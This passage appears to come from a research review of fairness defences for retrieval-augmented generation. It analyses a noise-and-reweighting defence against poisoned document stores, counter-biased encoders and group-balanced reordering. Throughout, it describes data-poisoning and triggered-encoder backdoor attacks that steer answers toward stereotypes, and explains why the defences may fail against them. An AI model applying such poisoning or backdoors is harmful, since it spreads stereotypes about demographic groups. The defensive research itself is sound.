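An audit of the whole system could find such a disparity, because it doesn't need a secret trigger to appear. An audit of the generator alone, or one done before the documents were added, would miss it.

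### A fairness defence tested under attack

Wang and colleagues also built a two-stage defence and evaluated it on the poisoned system. Theirs is one of the few direct tests of a fairness method under attack.

The first stage tries to stop poisoned documents from dominating retrieval. It makes several copies of the question's vector, adds random noise to each, retrieves documents for the original and every copy, and pools the results. Each document d then gets a score:

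score(d) = w₁ · f(d) + w₂ / r(d)

Here f(d) is the share of searches that found the document, r(d) is its average rank in those searches, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Suppose there are five searches and both weights are 0.5. A document ranked first in all five searches gets a score of 1. A document that appears in two, with an average rank of 4, gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325. The generator receives the documents with the highest scores.

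This should work if a poisoned document ranks highly only for the exact question the attacker expected. But documents that rank highly every time get high scores. If the attacker has made a document's vector point in almost the same direction as the question's, a little noise will lower their similarity, but the document will still outrank the others. The defence could then give the poisoned document a perfect score.

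The second stage deals with whatever gets through. For each group, it counts the stereotyped descriptions (s) and counter-stereotyped descriptions (a) in the retrieved documents:

bias = (s − a) / (s + a)

fairness score = 1 − average size of the bias across groups

If the documents contain six stereotyped descriptions of one group and two counter-stereotyped ones, the bias and the fairness score are both 0.5. The system adds a stronger fairness instruction to the prompt when the score is lower. It then checks whether the answer is closer to the stereotype than to its opposite, and generates a new answer under further constraints if the difference is too large. Wang and colleagues also propose generating several answers and choosing the fairest.

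The table shows the share of stereotyped answers among those that picked a man or a woman. Wang and colleagues report the defended rates and the relative improvements, from which the undefended rates can be calculated. The counts in brackets come from combining these rates with the fairness scores in the same results, which are consistent with 15 questions per row. The counts can't be recovered where the rate is 50%.

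| Model | Framing | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Positive | 57% (4 of 7) | 64% (7 of 11) | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Negative | 50% | 20% (2 of 10) | 0% (0 of 2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Positive | 100% (6 of 6) | 83% (5 of 6) | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Negative | 100% (9 of 9) | 63% (5 of 8) | 20% (1 of 5) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Positive | 90% (9 of 10) | 50% | 0% (0 of 4) |
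| Qwen-2.5-32B | Negative | 92% (11 of 12) | 44% (4 of 9) | 67% (2 of 3) |
| Llama-3-8B | Positive | 92% (12 of 13) | 45% (5 of 11) | 67% (4 of 6) |
| Llama-3-8B | Negative | 82% (9 of 11) | 56% (5 of 9) | 50% |

Averaged over the eight rows, the stereotyped share fell from 83% without a defence to 53% with the first stage and 38% with both. Adding the second stage raised the share in two rows, but the counts suggest that it did not make the results worse. On the 15 positive questions, Llama gave 12 stereotyped answers without a defence, 5 with the first stage and 4 with both. Its share rose with the second stage only because its counter-stereotyped answers fell from 6 to 2.

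The reduction is real but is based on very few answers. Wang and colleagues describe the two rates of 0% as complete elimination of bias, but one comes from four answers and the other from two. In the remaining cases the models presumably chose "can't be determined", so the defence may have worked largely by making them decline to answer, as fairness instructions did in other BBQ tests. The paper's "accuracy" figure seems to count only counter-stereotyped choices, so it doesn't show whether declining was correct.

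GPT-4o-mini may also have faced a weaker attack. Its rates without a defense, 57% and 50%, match those Wang and colleagues report elsewhere for an older poisoning method, whereas BRRA produced 12 stereotyped answers out of 15 with either framing.

Nobody seems to have tried this defence on BiasRAG. The first stage would probably do little, because it adds noise after the tampered encoder has already moved the question's vector towards the stereotype. The second stage looks more promising because it reacts to the documents the system retrieves, so it could respond to a triggered question even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. But the defender would need to have listed the target group and to recognise the stereotypes in the documents.

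### Clean documents can still make answers less fair

Removing every poisoned document might not restore the fairness the generator has without retrieval. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave two GPT-4o models and two Llama models documents that excluded all the biased examples. All four models were less fair than they were without retrieval when predicting students' reading scores. Fairness also fell for most of the bias categories in the other tests.

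Hu and colleagues suggest that documents make a model more confident, so it answers "I do not know" less often and gives more answers that could be biased. Their choice of documents may have added to this effect. The clean documents for BBQ were questions whose text contained the answer, paired with the correct answer, so they gave the model examples in which a definite answer was right.

Partial cleaning can also fail because biased documents about one trait sometimes made answers about another less fair. With GPT-4o, for example, biased documents about nationality worsened results in some categories involving race, even though the documents about race were clean. A developer who checks the store only for racism and sexism could therefore miss documents about other traits that make answers about race and gender less fair.

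Retrieval doesn't always reduce fairness. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that a fairly balanced retriever lowered the overall bias of strongly biased models. It also found that Gemma and Mistral refused far fewer requests when given documents, which is consistent with Hu and colleagues' explanation.

Hu and colleagues tried different ways of processing biased documents. Summarising the documents before generation reduced toxicity most, while reordering them by relevance had little effect. A summary may drop insulting language but could keep a politely worded stereotype that several documents repeat.

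### Would fairer retrieval help?

One method deliberately biases the encoder in the opposite direction to the rest of the system. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, asked questions that either a man's or a woman's name could answer correctly, such as who is a famous athlete. They scored bias from −1 (always men) to +1 (always women) and found an approximately linear relationship:

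R = s · E + L + ε

R is the bias of the whole system, E is the bias of the retrieved documents, and L is the bias of the generator without retrieval. The sensitivity s measures how strongly the documents affect the answer, and ε covers everything else.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the generator scored −0.52, the ordinary encoder −0.25 and the whole system −0.62. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned encoders to favour documents about women by different amounts, and found that the system would reach zero with an encoder at +0.38, while a neutral encoder would leave it biased towards men. The method also worked when an encoder with 109 million parameters was paired with a generator with 405 billion.

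The same formula suggests why this would not stop a backdoor. Suppose a trigger shifts the bias of the retrieved documents by Δ:

R with trigger − R without trigger = s · Δ

Counter-biasing changes E on ordinary questions, but the difference depends only on s and Δ. The figures for Llama imply that s is close to 1, so if a trigger shifted the documents by −0.8, a system balanced at zero would move to about −0.8. The fine-tuning could weaken the backdoor and make Δ smaller, but only as a side effect. Poisoning the store raises a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that a balanced system stayed close to zero when the mix of documents changed slightly, but moved away as the change grew.

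Another method, from *Fair RAG* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2026), reorders the retrieved documents so that the group mix stays near a chosen target at every point in the list. It measures any remaining skew and uses it to make small corrections to the generator's output scores, mainly for close decisions. Of the methods compared on predicting people's occupations, this one produced the smallest gap between groups, with little loss of accuracy.

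Rebalancing should help when the attack works by over-representing one group, for example by retrieving only documents in which women are victims of domestic violence. It would do much less against BiasRAG. If someone asks about Jewish people, nearly all the relevant documents are about that group, and the harm comes from what they say. A list of five hostile documents about one group and five neutral ones about another would also count as balanced. Small corrections to close decisions are unlikely to reverse an answer that the documents strongly support.

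Some work on "fair" retrieval addresses a different problem. In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2024) study whether documents and their sources get equal exposure, from which we can infer little about how the answers treat demographic groups.

Filtering by content may suit these attacks better. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) describes BiasDef, which removes slanted passages before the generator reads them. It was designed for attacks that push an opinion, so it applies to demographic disparities only by analogy. Tran and colleagues also describe RobustRAG, which answers from each document separately and then combines the answers. If one of five retrieved documents is poisoned, the answers from the other four can outweigh its answer, but a tampered encoder might retrieve mostly poisoned documents.

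A developer could also apply the paired-prompt check to retrieval alone, by comparing the documents the system finds for each question and its copy. This takes less compute than generating a second answer. The check makes sense only when the group shouldn't matter, since questions about Jewish and Sikh history ought to retrieve different documents. It would also raise many false alarms, because irrelevant demographic cues often change what a system retrieves even without an attacker.
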